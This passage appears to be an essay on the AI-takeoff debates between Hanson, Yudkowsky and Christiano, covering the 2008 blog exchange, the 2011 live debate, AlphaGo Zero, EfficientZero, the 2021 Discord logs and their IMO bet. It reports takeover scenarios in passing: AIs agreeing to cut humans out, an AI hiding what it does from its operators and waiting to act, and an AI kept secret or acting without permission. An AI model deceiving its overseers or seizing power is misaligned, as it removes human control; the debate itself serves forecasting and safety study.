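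These accounts overlap, since both depend on how much a mind's design can improve, but they don't identify the same point. Locality mattered less to Yudkowsky than to Hanson. Yudkowsky commented under Hanson's summary that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't get far ahead of one another than that AIs as a group won't get far ahead of us, and that once the group was far ahead, its members could easily agree to cut humans out. Hanson answered that the AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. Locality was therefore close to a crux for Hanson on whether advanced AI would be a disaster, but not for Yudkowsky.

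They also had jumps of very different sizes in mind. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting that an AI's capability would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which he put at sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, so the twenty insights that Hanson had dismissed as far too few would cover that whole stage if both men were measuring the same thing. They probably weren't, since Hanson meant total capacity to get things done, something like economic output, and Yudkowsky didn't give a unit. Nobody followed this up, though it was one of the few places where the two had given comparable numbers.

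### How well they understood each other

Hanson had started well by the standards of double crux. On 10 November, he wrote out Yudkowsky's argument as best he could and asked whether his version was close enough to be worth answering. Yudkowsky replied with a different version, said he was rushed, and added that Hanson seemed to think, wrongly, that he knew what Yudkowsky would say next.

A few days later they came closer. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a race will outdo the rest, such as how easily rivals can copy one another and how much depends on a few design choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list once Hanson had reworded a sentence, and Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. It was one of the factors Yudkowsky thought about most,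 but Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood it. Within a week they had roughly located their disagreement on a shared list, but they spent the next month arguing about recursivity without agreeing on what it was.

Hanson and Yudkowsky understood each other less well as the posts went on. On 9 December, Hanson described Yudkowsky's vision as a grand saga in which a small team of geniuses builds "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky answered, "I don't think this represents my views even poorly". Two days later he listed his positions without arguing for them, because he thought the two had to get the positions straight before they could discuss justifications. He suspected that Hanson had not read all the posts explaining them. Hanson also corrected Yudkowsky. For instance, Yudkowsky gave the wrong doubling time for the em economy and changed his text when Hanson pointed this out.

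Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed bringing in a referee. Hanson relied on growth economics, which he said thousands of specialists had tested over decades, and objected that Yudkowsky's concepts had no such record. Yudkowsky asked whether they should consult James Miller, the economist who had written a guest post. Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones instead. Yudkowsky wanted someone neither of them had influenced, so he asked whether Hanson and Jones had already discussed the subject. Hanson said Jones knew and liked Hanson's growth paper, and offered to email Jones's reply to one of Yudkowsky's posts. The book doesn't include a referee's verdict.

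In their closing posts, neither man gave a probability for a foom or said he had changed his mind. Hanson called the chances "rather small" but approved of Yudkowsky's working on the problem, as long as it didn't take too much attention from other issues. Yudkowsky clarified that his argument would hold for a takeoff of two years as well as for one of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. This exchange could have led to a testable claim about secrecy, but it came at the end, after Yudkowsky had said he felt burned by the conversation.

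### The live debate of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at a private event held by Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. This time they had a moderator and a fixed motion, that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. The motion was about locality, which was how Hanson framed their disagreement.

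Talking face to face divided the dispute more clearly than either man had in writing. Hanson argued that a machine in somebody's basement would start far behind humanity and stay there unless it could somehow inherit what people already know. He compared minds to cities. Few people would move to a better-planned New York built in the desert, because a city's value comes from the number of people in it and all the things they do. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between claiming that nobody could build a mind vastly better than ours and claiming that somebody could but no single project would get there first. Hanson granted that a box vastly smarter than any million people would be a problem, and said the question was how likely this was.

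Even so, they drew different conclusions from evidence they both knew. Yudkowsky thought a small change in brain architecture had been enough for humans to outcompete chimpanzees, while Hanson thought humans did so because language let them accumulate culture. Yudkowsky mentioned Aumann's theorem and said it was embarrassing that they still disagreed.

Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky 45–40 before the debate and Hanson 33–32 after it. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and thought the result reflected little on him, because people with contrarian views usually win such debates. A commenter on his post noted that twenty of the original voters were missing from the second count, while the margin had moved by only six. Some of the missing voters may have become undecided, but the totals don't show how many did so and how many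 left early.

### AlphaGo Zero

The first major piece of disputed evidence in the debate came in October 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days. Earlier versions had used one neural network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both.

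In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The system had a simple design and started far behind human players, but it surpassed them without using the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over many centuries. Yudkowsky also argued that, on Hanson's view, one laboratory should not have been able to pull so far ahead, because it should have needed components developed all over the market. He acknowledged that most of his case in 2008 had been about self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, but he thought the speed of its progress was worth noting.

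Hanson was unmoved. He thought the best evidence about how complex a powerful, general system must be would come from systems that are already powerful and general, such as the human brain. He also saw the complexity of the broadest existing systems as useful evidence, but he learned very little from the fact that one capable program relied mainly on one simple tool.

Each reading makes sense given what its author thought Hanson's view predicted. Suppose AlphaGo Zero was 60% likely if Yudkowsky was right about architecture. Yudkowsky could think it was only 20% likely if Hanson was right, in which case it favors Yudkowsky's view by three to one. Hanson could say that his view was about general abilities and had always allowed for simple solutions to narrow problems like Go, so the result was 50% likely if he was right. In that case it favors Yudkowsky's view by only 1.2 to one.

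If Yudkowsky began at 80% and Hanson at 20%, and each updated on his own reading of the result, Yudkowsky would rise to 92% and Hanson to 23%. The gap would grow from 60 points to 69, even though both estimates rose. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. In 2008, neither man had written down how likely such a result would be if Hanson's view were correct. By 2017 they knew the result, and each had an obvious reason to prefer the estimate that favored his own view.

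In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would be influenced by examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, or by important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates. A supporter of Yudkowsky could offer AlphaGo Zero as an example of such an innovation, but Hanson and the supporter would still have to agree on whether success at one game counts.

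Language models are harder to dismiss as narrow. Daniel Kokotajlo commented some years later that much of Yudkowsky's post also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They combined a simple, standard architecture with a great deal of computing power, and GPT-3 beat more specialised programs at tasks it had not been specifically trained for. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is close to what Hanson meant by inheriting our content. They fit both Yudkowsky's expectation that a simple design could be general and Hanson's that a machine would need much of what people already know.

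Yudkowsky conceded in a later post that during the 2010s deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than his forecasts, which moved him further from Hanson's position. Hanson had expected brain emulation to come first, but as Astral Codex Ten explains, machine learning has advanced much faster. By the time Yudkowsky next argued at length about takeoff, his main opponent was Christiano, who had revised Hanson's case for gradual change and added arguments that didn't depend on brain emulation.

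## The 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff on Discord, on and off, from 14 September to 27 November 2021. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) edited the logs and published them between November 2021 and early 2022 as part of a longer series. MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw", and they include crossed messages, half-finished sentences and participants leaving to go to bed.

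Much of the series is about how hard it will be to make advanced AI do what its makers intend. Six of the logs concern takeoff, and three of those cover the argument from Christiano's 2018 essay to the point where he had mostly stopped trying to explain his view. Cotra joined the two men for some of the discussion. Others asked questions, including the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a chatroom, unlike on the blog in 2008, each man could ask what the other meant and often get an answer within a minute, and a third person could interrupt when they talked past each other.

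### Growth on trend until the end

The conversation began with Yudkowsky typing objections to the essay, heading by heading, at Ngo's request. He spent most of five hours on this before Christiano replied that evening. Yudkowsky objected to the wording of the doubling test and was nearly certain that no four-year doubling would come first.

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay near its trend until some AI could bypass the economy and build what it wanted without permission. His reasons were largely economic. World output is the sum of a vast number of products, each made in many stages, so a big improvement at one stage hardly raises the total. He argued that regulation slows growth further. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to use it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Rich countries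 restrict housebuilding and immigration even though more of either would raise output, and he didn't expect them to treat AI any better. He also thought a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations would be almost worthless unless somebody built a new city around it.

Christiano replied that housing and healthcare were not where he expected rapid growth to start. He was thinking of factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and data centres, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. In the next log, a conversation among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra added that companies could use AI in research, manufacturing and shipping without facing the rules that apply to products sold to the public. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its own chips.

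Yudkowsky conceded that if every stage of chip manufacturing could absorb much more AI, with no other bottlenecks, that would matter more to a foom than he usually imagined. Even a 10% rise in world output would feel to him like part of the story if it happened because the production of computing power had quadrupled from 2.5% of the economy. Christiano expected computer hardware and software to make up 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. The two agreed more about what could happen in the chip industry than about what would happen to total output, which is the quantity in Christiano's test.

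On the first evening, Christiano described his "main update from this conversation". He had supposed that if Yudkowsky expected a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere, he must also expect hugely profitable AI products to come out of nowhere. He now understood that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to get in the way of such products. Christiano understood Yudkowsky's view better as a result, but the disagreement became harder to test, because they could no longer use money, their best general measure of whether an AI system was a big deal, to tell the two views apart.

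### Whether a slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's case for slow takeoff depended on a slightly weaker AI arriving first and having almost as large an effect on growth and military power. He expected investors to fund the weaker AI, because anyone willing to pay a large sum for an AI that could take over the world would also have paid half as much, six months earlier, for one that could only transform it.

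Yudkowsky accepted that a precursor of some kind would exist. He denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have 95% of the effect, or even 10% of it, and he gave several ways in which the inference could fail:

- A small technical difference can make a large difference in ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, contained little that was new compared with the AI technology before it, and it still broke the trend in Go performance.
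- A small difference in ability can make a large difference in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has good reason to act.
- Self-improvement has a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and what happens depends on whether the multiplication factor is above or below one.

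In the reactor example, a neutron population that is multiplied by 0.999 each generation shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The two factors differ by 0.2%, but the final populations differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

Yudkowsky asked for historical cases that supported Christiano's view. He said that no company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and that no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin had handled a tenth as many transactions.

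In reply, Christiano pictured AI doubling its output about once a year while people do the research. Once AI takes over the research, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it first matched their speed. He argued that if one system could foom in a day, a system that could foom in a month would have existed years earlier and foomed first.

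The doubling times in Christiano's sequence add up to 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so growth reaches infinity after a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 model of the chip industry. The disagreement was therefore mostly about the years before AI takes over the research and much less about the months afterwards.

Yudkowsky would not accept the sequence because he didn't think anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. He asked what would be on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be a "cool thing to measure" but didn't think it was obviously relevant to anything important.

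They then discussed which historical comparison fit AI best. Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was an equally good example for his side. Christiano thought the aeroplane supported his own view, because the first one was barely useful and took many years of industrial work to become important.

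Christiano did change his estimate about Go programs, the one case where they had good data. Before DeepMind got involved, Go programs had improved by roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. He first put DeepMind's best program five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky questioned the units, and Christiano went back to DeepMind's figures, which put the program about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and for self-play exaggerating ratings, he settled on about ten years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". Neither man drew a new conclusion about takeoff. Christiano thought the jump was possible because so few people had worked on Go before, and he expected nothing similar in a field with billions of dollars behind it.

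### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky relied most on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans that he had already used against Hanson. He argued that natural selection trained our ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same brain turned out to work for everything else, including metallurgy and nuclear physics. He reasoned that since selection changes only a few genes at a time, a small change to something like a chimpanzee's brain must be enough to widen its abilities enormously, and that an AI developer could stumble on a similar change.

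Christiano had tried to explain this in the essay by saying that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. A trait that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly when something related to it improves, but AI companies will be working on usefulness all along, so it should rise steadily. Yudkowsky answered that this only showed that AI *might* develop differently from human intelligence. He said that to support a slow takeoff, Christiano needed a positive reason to think that AI would become useful enough to double the economy years before anyone found the general kind of intelligence. He also thought the human case proved that this kind exists and that a fairly simple search can find it.

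Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his view would change if the difference between chimpanzees and humans turned out to be mostly brain size. He said that it would be a "pretty different world", in which intelligence was less dangerous. This is close to what Sabien meant by a crux. Christiano thought the difference was mainly size, or the number of neurons, so for a while the three seemed to have found a crux that he and Yudkowsky shared.

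Yudkowsky argued against the size theory by pointing to other animals. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have carried bigger brains with less burden relative to their size than our ancestors could. If size were enough, he argued, one of these lines should have become intelligent long ago. Christiano replied that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds, so whatever was special had started long before humans split from chimpanzees. He guessed that elephants would have produced a clever species within tens of millions of years, or perhaps 100 million, if primates hadn't done so first. He also extrapolated from the relation between brain size and intelligence among living people to estimate that a chimpanzee should be about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40, which seemed roughly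 right to him. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, so they are poor evidence of what a smaller healthy brain could do.

After about 45 minutes, Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had given reasons to think that brains improved in design between dinosaurs and humans, but none for a major improvement between chimpanzees and humans. He said that his model did not require one in the same way, and apologised for having answered a different question. They then tried using numbers. Christiano was willing to accept one big design change in the human line if Yudkowsky accepted about ten earlier ones. Yudkowsky asked about 27 changes in the human line and 243 before it. Christiano agreed, but soon added that 27 changes of that size weren't plausible. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "again feeling confused about cruxes".

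The apparent crux did not settle the disagreement because Yudkowsky and Christiano meant different things by "mostly brain size" and because there was little evidence. Human intelligence has evolved only once that we know of, and Christiano claimed only that his account explained the facts about as well as Yudkowsky's.

### Cotra's translations

Cotra tried several times to restate the disagreement in terms both men would accept. She first pointed out that Yudkowsky might not expect AI technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said in the past that going from below human ability to above it could take two hours in the middle of a foom, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She suggested that Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky thought anything in between was possible.

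This led to the clearest statement of the disagreement in Christiano and colleagues, which concerned how long a given AI system would need to foom with no human help. Christiano thought this time would fall smoothly, perhaps halving each year. A system that fooms in two years would then come about 13 years before one that fooms in two hours, since two years is about 8,800 times as long, or about 13 halvings. Yudkowsky expected a threshold. Cotra summarized Yudkowsky's view as the time dropping from infinity to a fairly small number, and Christiano's as the time dropping from infinity to a fairly large number and going down from there. Christiano called this "probably the main important disagreement".

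They now disagreed about the shape of one curve, but nobody could measure any point on it. Christiano thought that making an existing AI foom would be a big engineering project that nobody would undertake, because the result would be uselessly slow. They also disagreed about GPT-3, which already existed. Yudkowsky didn't think it would foom even if it had billions of times longer to think. Christiano agreed that it would just go on producing web pages, but he thought this showed only that it wasn't trying to foom, not that it couldn't. He felt it wasn't missing a "core of generality" and expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level. Yudkowsky expected them to need a major change in architecture first.

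Cotra later summarized Christiano's view of the parallel with evolution, in which both brains and AI get their big inventions early, when the products are still poor, and then improve for a long time through scaling and routine adjustments. Christiano said that sounded "vaguely right". Cotra also observed that each man thought both evolution and the history of technology supported his own view, and neither disputed this.

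### EfficientZero

In early November, Yudkowsky posted a new result that he thought, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of current AI. EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames each, about two hours of play. MuZero, the DeepMind system it built on, had trained on 200 million frames. This suggested that a system could learn from up to 2,000 times less experience, an ability Yudkowsky regarded as central to progress towards human-level AI.

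The log published as Christiano and Yudkowsky shows how this figure came down. Shah noted that EfficientZero scored about 2.7 times the previous best on the same number of frames. Yudkowsky answered, reasonably, that a ratio of scores means little and that they should ask how many frames the older system would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a version of MuZero that learns repeatedly from its past games would need about four times as many.

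Christiano found this unsurprising. He guessed that the benchmark had improved fourfold two years before and twofold the next year. With the new fourfold gain, the total would be 32-fold over three years, or a little more than threefold a year, so the latest step was only slightly larger than usual. He suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, which would make it somewhat more surprising. But he also saw why it might have been easy to get. The previous record belonged to a small academic group whose system predicted the game in detail but didn't plan ahead, and EfficientZero combined that detailed prediction with the planning used in MuZero, which predicted less.

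Ngo raised a better objection than the size of the jump. DeepMind had neglected learning from little data, even though it believed this was on the path to human-level AI. If Christiano expected smooth progress because people would be working hard on whatever led there, that neglect counted against his view. Christiano said that learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value and didn't resemble anything that people do, so he wasn't surprised that DeepMind had left it alone. Ngo asked why, in that case, DeepMind had worked on Atari at all. Beth Barnes, another participant, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said that DeepMind had tried the method before it was focusing on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and ignored it for a while.

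On 5 November, Karnofsky asked why the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate. He had expected Yudkowsky either to dispute the fourfold figure or to withdraw the claim of falsification, and Yudkowsky had done neither. Yudkowsky said that the confusion was probably his fault. He had first thought that the gain was tenfold to a hundredfold. If it was fourfold over two years, that was the normal speed of software improvement and didn't challenge Christiano's view. The two men had argued at length about what the result meant without agreeing how large it would have to be to matter.

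Three weeks later, Christiano pointed out that several things in the episode had turned out the boring way, as he would have predicted, and said he should get some credit each time. Yudkowsky agreed: "you win a Bayes point." He said he had rushed in with exciting news without allowing for how authors present their results. Christiano agreed that it was a small update and that the size of the gain was still uncertain.

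Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Christiano gives a 10% chance that a given AI result will be a big jump and Yudkowsky gives it 30%. A big jump is then three times as likely on Yudkowsky's view, which makes it about 1.6 bits of evidence for him, where one bit is evidence twice as likely on one view as on the other. An ordinary result is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely on Christiano's view, which makes it 0.36 bits of evidence for him. So it takes more than four ordinary results to cancel one jump, and someone who remembers only the jumps will think Yudkowsky is winning even when he isn't. Christiano made this complaint during the argument, saying that Yudkowsky could not win by citing isolated events to which Christiano gave 10%, unless Yudkowsky gave them more than 10% himself and accepted that it would count against him when they didn't happen.

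### The assumption about crowded fields

During their argument about EfficientZero, Yudkowsky said Christiano's view seemed to have a "load-bearing assumption" that the research leading to world-shaking AI must be in the mainstream, where the money is, rather than in some odd corner. He reasoned that if it were in a corner, even Christiano would have to allow a huge leap there, because nobody would have invested enough to make progress gradual. Christiano replied, "Something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption."

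Christiano ranked AI fields by how crowded they were. From least to most crowded, they were EfficientZero's area, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected work on anything close to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, to be far more crowded than any of these. He thought even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

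Yudkowsky had argued against this idea in September. He cited the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that innovation depends on secrets, things that people could find out but mostly haven't. He said Christiano could be right only if there were no such secret about AI, so that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. He thought a world like that would be much more sensible than ours and would have had vaccine factories waiting when Covid-19 arrived. He conceded that the path to advanced AI might happen to run through a crowded field but didn't see how Christiano could know that in advance.

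When asked what would "seriously challenge" his view before transformative AI was obviously close, Christiano named big AI applications that come from clever insights in uncrowded fields. He would have been "actually for real surprised" if the Atari method had turned out to be crucial to making robots work, which he didn't expect because much larger and better-funded teams were working on robots. A single clear example would be enough to challenge his view if the stakes were within a few orders of magnitude of transformative AI, and would falsify it if they were closer than that.

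For Christiano, this assumption was close to a crux. If the work was in a neglected corner, he would have little reason to expect slow takeoff. It mattered less to Yudkowsky, who had already written that he expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" even if the path ran through a busy and profitable industry. Settling the question could therefore have closed much of the gap if Yudkowsky was right about it, but would have narrowed it only a little if Christiano was.

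### Why they could not find a bet on takeoff

On 21 September, Christiano offered to bet on nearly anything, including language models' revenue and benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries and the cost of computing. He told Yudkowsky to name the topic. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events such as AlphaGo surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. If that was true, Christiano argued, Yudkowsky should be able to win a bet against him on something.

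Yudkowsky said that he didn't know much about the period before the end. For the next few years, he and Christiano would both extrapolate trends, as good forecasters do, and so would predict the same things. Cotra argued that since he expected the end much sooner than she and Christiano did, they must surely disagree about something before 2030. Yudkowsky did offer one general prediction, that AI would pass ever more quickly from barely managing a task to beating every human at it. Christiano was delighted and asked him to name a domain. Yudkowsky then worried that someone would collect data showing exactly that trend and that Christiano would simply extrapolate it. Christiano suggested predicting how long AI would take to get from the level of an average high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which they later bet.

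Yudkowsky also wanted to place cheap bets across a portfolio of trends, expecting some to break upwards. In 2015 he could not have said that Go in particular would break its trend, only that something would. Cotra suggested six benchmarks, and Christiano said that any way of counting how often trends break would do. Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano would offer him odds he wanted to accept, since Christiano also believed that something might break upwards.

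They came closest to a direct disagreement over economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that would be "genuinely hard". He could win a bet on this only if the world ended first, in which case he could not collect. They agreed that they needed some way for him to get credit earlier, and ended the session there.

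The following week they tried to list signs that would show whether they were living in Christiano's world or Yudkowsky's, which they called the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse". Yudkowsky said he would count it as evidence for Christiano's view if a company such as Tesla were excitedly preparing to build a factory that could copy itself. He would take spending of more than $50 billion on a single AI project as weak evidence, and $10 trillion as perhaps 20 times as likely in Christiano's world, enough to move someone from even odds to about 95% confidence in Christiano's view. Christiano's signs for Yudkowsky's world were slow growth in the AI industry, AI that looked very capable but wasn't much use, and sudden breaks in the relation between a model's size and its performance. He said all of these would be hard to pin down, and they never turned the list into questions with dates.

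In November the search stalled again for the same reason. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know how to point to a future event on which Christiano would have strong opinions, because whenever he tried, Christiano told him that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano was forecasting. Yudkowsky admitted that his own view had a similar problem, since it mostly held that the future is hard to predict. Christiano didn't think they were in the same position, and expected to do better than Yudkowsky on almost any question they could write down.

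Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement about machine translation. Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to converse almost seamlessly in 2024 with an artist who spoke no English. Christiano predicted real-time translation about as good as a strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible, with Google probably well ahead and little profit in it. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be little profit. He asked whether a clever trick that halved training time would be consistent with Christiano's view, and it would. On every question that Yudkowsky thought might separate them, either Christiano needed more facts about the industry or they gave the same answer.

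Finally, Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could apply Christiano's model, the software industry of 1980 to 2000 refuted it, because small teams kept beating big companies. Christiano replied, "I understand that you can't operate my model, and I've mostly given up". He preferred to just make predictions.

Both complaints have some merit. Christiano had named numbers, topics and conditions, while Yudkowsky had committed to very few. But by Christiano's account, most AI research at the time was too small and uncompetitive to test the part of his view they disagreed about most, so his willingness to bet on everything else put that part at little risk.

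### Cheetahs

Yudkowsky gave the clearest account of the disagreement minutes after Christiano said he had given up. He described general intelligence as a substance, G, that brains produce. A small amount isn't worth much. For most of history the fastest animals were cheetahs and falcons, and humans needed an enormous amount of G before they could build a car. An investor who cared about running would have funded better cheetahs and ignored humans until very late. Similarly, he argued, companies might fund profitable robots and neglect the research that leads to general AI, because early versions of that AI would make poor robots.

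Christiano had trouble following the analogy at first, and the two went through it step by step, each checking that the other agreed. Natural selection on cheetahs stood for engineers improving robots, and selection on human ancestors stood for people developing general AI. The engineers wouldn't copy the AI developers, because the early AIs would be bad robots. Yudkowsky agreed with all this and added that, in the human case, the ability to build something faster than a cheetah came only just before the ability to take over the world.

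Christiano then explained where they disagreed. He cared much more about when AI could replace the people who design better robots, or better AI, than about when it could be a better robot itself. Evolution offers no parallel, because early humans could not assist natural selection. He thought that general AI would be mediocre before it was great, and that even a mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research, so heavy investment would begin years before the end. To Yudkowsky, the arrival of an AI that could replace the designers sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or had already ended.

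This states the disagreement in terms of something people can observe. Either AI spends some years doing a growing share of research and development without causing a catastrophe, or it goes from contributing little to taking over in a very short time. It also fits what Cotra had found in September, since the time an AI needs to foom depends on how fast it can do research unaided. But Yudkowsky and Christiano had no agreed measure of how much research AI was doing, and they moved on to whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an elephant in a fight. Christiano thought it would, with some practice. Yudkowsky wondered whether this "strange viewpoint" was a crux. Christiano said it bore on whether general AI resembles other machine learning, but changing his mind about it wouldn't be enough to make him expect fast takeoff.

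Yudkowsky ended the session by saying that disagreeing about the past was "more interesting, confusing, and perhaps productive" than disagreeing about the future.

### What the participants made of it

The series closed with a log between Shah and Yudkowsky, mostly about alignment. One of their disagreements, as Shah summarized it, resembles the takeoff debate. He expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change to something different in kind. Yudkowsky said optimists stay abstract because their plans look wrong as soon as anyone spells them out. Shah said he had the same experience with stories about doom, which seemed to him to lack concrete detail. Yudkowsky had also complained that Christiano was too abstract, and Christiano had answered that he had offered ten quantities to bet on.

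In March 2022 several participants answered questions in a public thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. One of the first comments discussed Ngo's conclusion that further debate with Yudkowsky would probably run into the same disagreement about how far to trust high-level abstractions. Ngo thought it would be more productive for people to learn Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to derive his conclusions themselves, and then look for clearer cruxes. Christiano appears to have replied that the trouble came more from differences in communication style than from differences in how the two men think. He was still somewhat sceptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the future, and had joined the discussion because he felt Yudkowsky was overselling it.

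Ngo also said that when one person finds another's forecasts vague, it may be because the other knows less about the subject or because the first is overconfident about it. He thought this happened in both directions, with Yudkowsky finding other people vague about how alignment could succeed and Christiano finding Yudkowsky vague about the next decade of machine learning.

In April 2022, Scott Alexander published a more readable summary for outsiders on Astral Codex Ten. In June, Christiano posted a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that once AI was having a large impact, the world would more likely take years than decades to become unrecognisable, with a real chance that it would take months. He still expected AI to get better at improving itself gradually, with no critical threshold. Both views were consistent with what he had argued in the chatroom.

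On the scale from restatement through mapping and movement to convergence, the conversations made the most progress on mapping. Restatement was uneven. On the first day Yudkowsky admitted that he could not have passed for a believer in one of Christiano's arguments, and in November he still could not apply Christiano's model. But when they were estimating the cost of the whole effort to build transformative AI, Yudkowsky typed a hidden prediction that Christiano's figure would be something as shocking as $10 trillion. Christiano, after reading it, said he often had roughly that figure in mind.

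Positions shifted on subsidiary points: how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's Go program had been, what Yudkowsky expected of commercial AI, and how much EfficientZero mattered. Neither man gave a probability for slow takeoff at the start or end of the three logs, so nobody can calculate whether the gap between them shrank.

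## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano left their 2021 talks with one disagreement that events could settle within a few years. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high-school students write proofs for six problems, split evenly between two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a perfect score of 42. The IMO Grand Challenge invited AI researchers to build a system that could win a gold medal. In November 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and asked Christiano for his figure.

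Christiano's snap judgment was that 2025 was out of reach, but within a week he had looked up past problems and the cut-off scores for gold and raised his figure to 8%. According to a commenter, he had competed at the olympiad in 2008. He later wrote on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, that his first reaction was "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He had seen no new AI results that week, so he didn't think the mistake had much to do with forecasting AI.

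Christiano (2022) published both men's numbers the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally problem 6, at any olympiad up to 2025. He invited Yudkowsky to bet on that too, but Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have given a number.

### What would count as a gold

The two men had worded their predictions differently. The Grand Challenge required developers to open-source their system before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was foolish because it could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed, so he predicted that "the technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano predicted that an AI built before one of the contests would win gold in it. A system that solved the July problems in December might satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

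A Manifold market on the bet would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had won gold. One trader wanted to run a new OpenAI model on the 2024 problems and settle the matter months early, while another objected that a model built after a contest could not qualify. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He thought he would have raised his probability to 10% if attempts on the 2025 problems could count until the end of the year.

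In 2025 he set out the terms on which he would concede:

- The developers must have built the system and chosen its settings before 15 July 2025, and must not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It has four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- It can write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it must choose one proof per problem to submit.
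- Only complete solutions count.
- A company can grade its own system's answers, as long as its conclusion looks defensible.

He also excluded results where a company made a hundred attempts and reported the best. Christiano wrote these terms alone, and they are much more careful than anything the two had agreed on in the chatroom.

### What a gold would be worth

Christiano kept score in bits of evidence, as the two had over EfficientZero. A gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's number as on his:

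Gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky

No gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, or about 0.13 bits for Christiano

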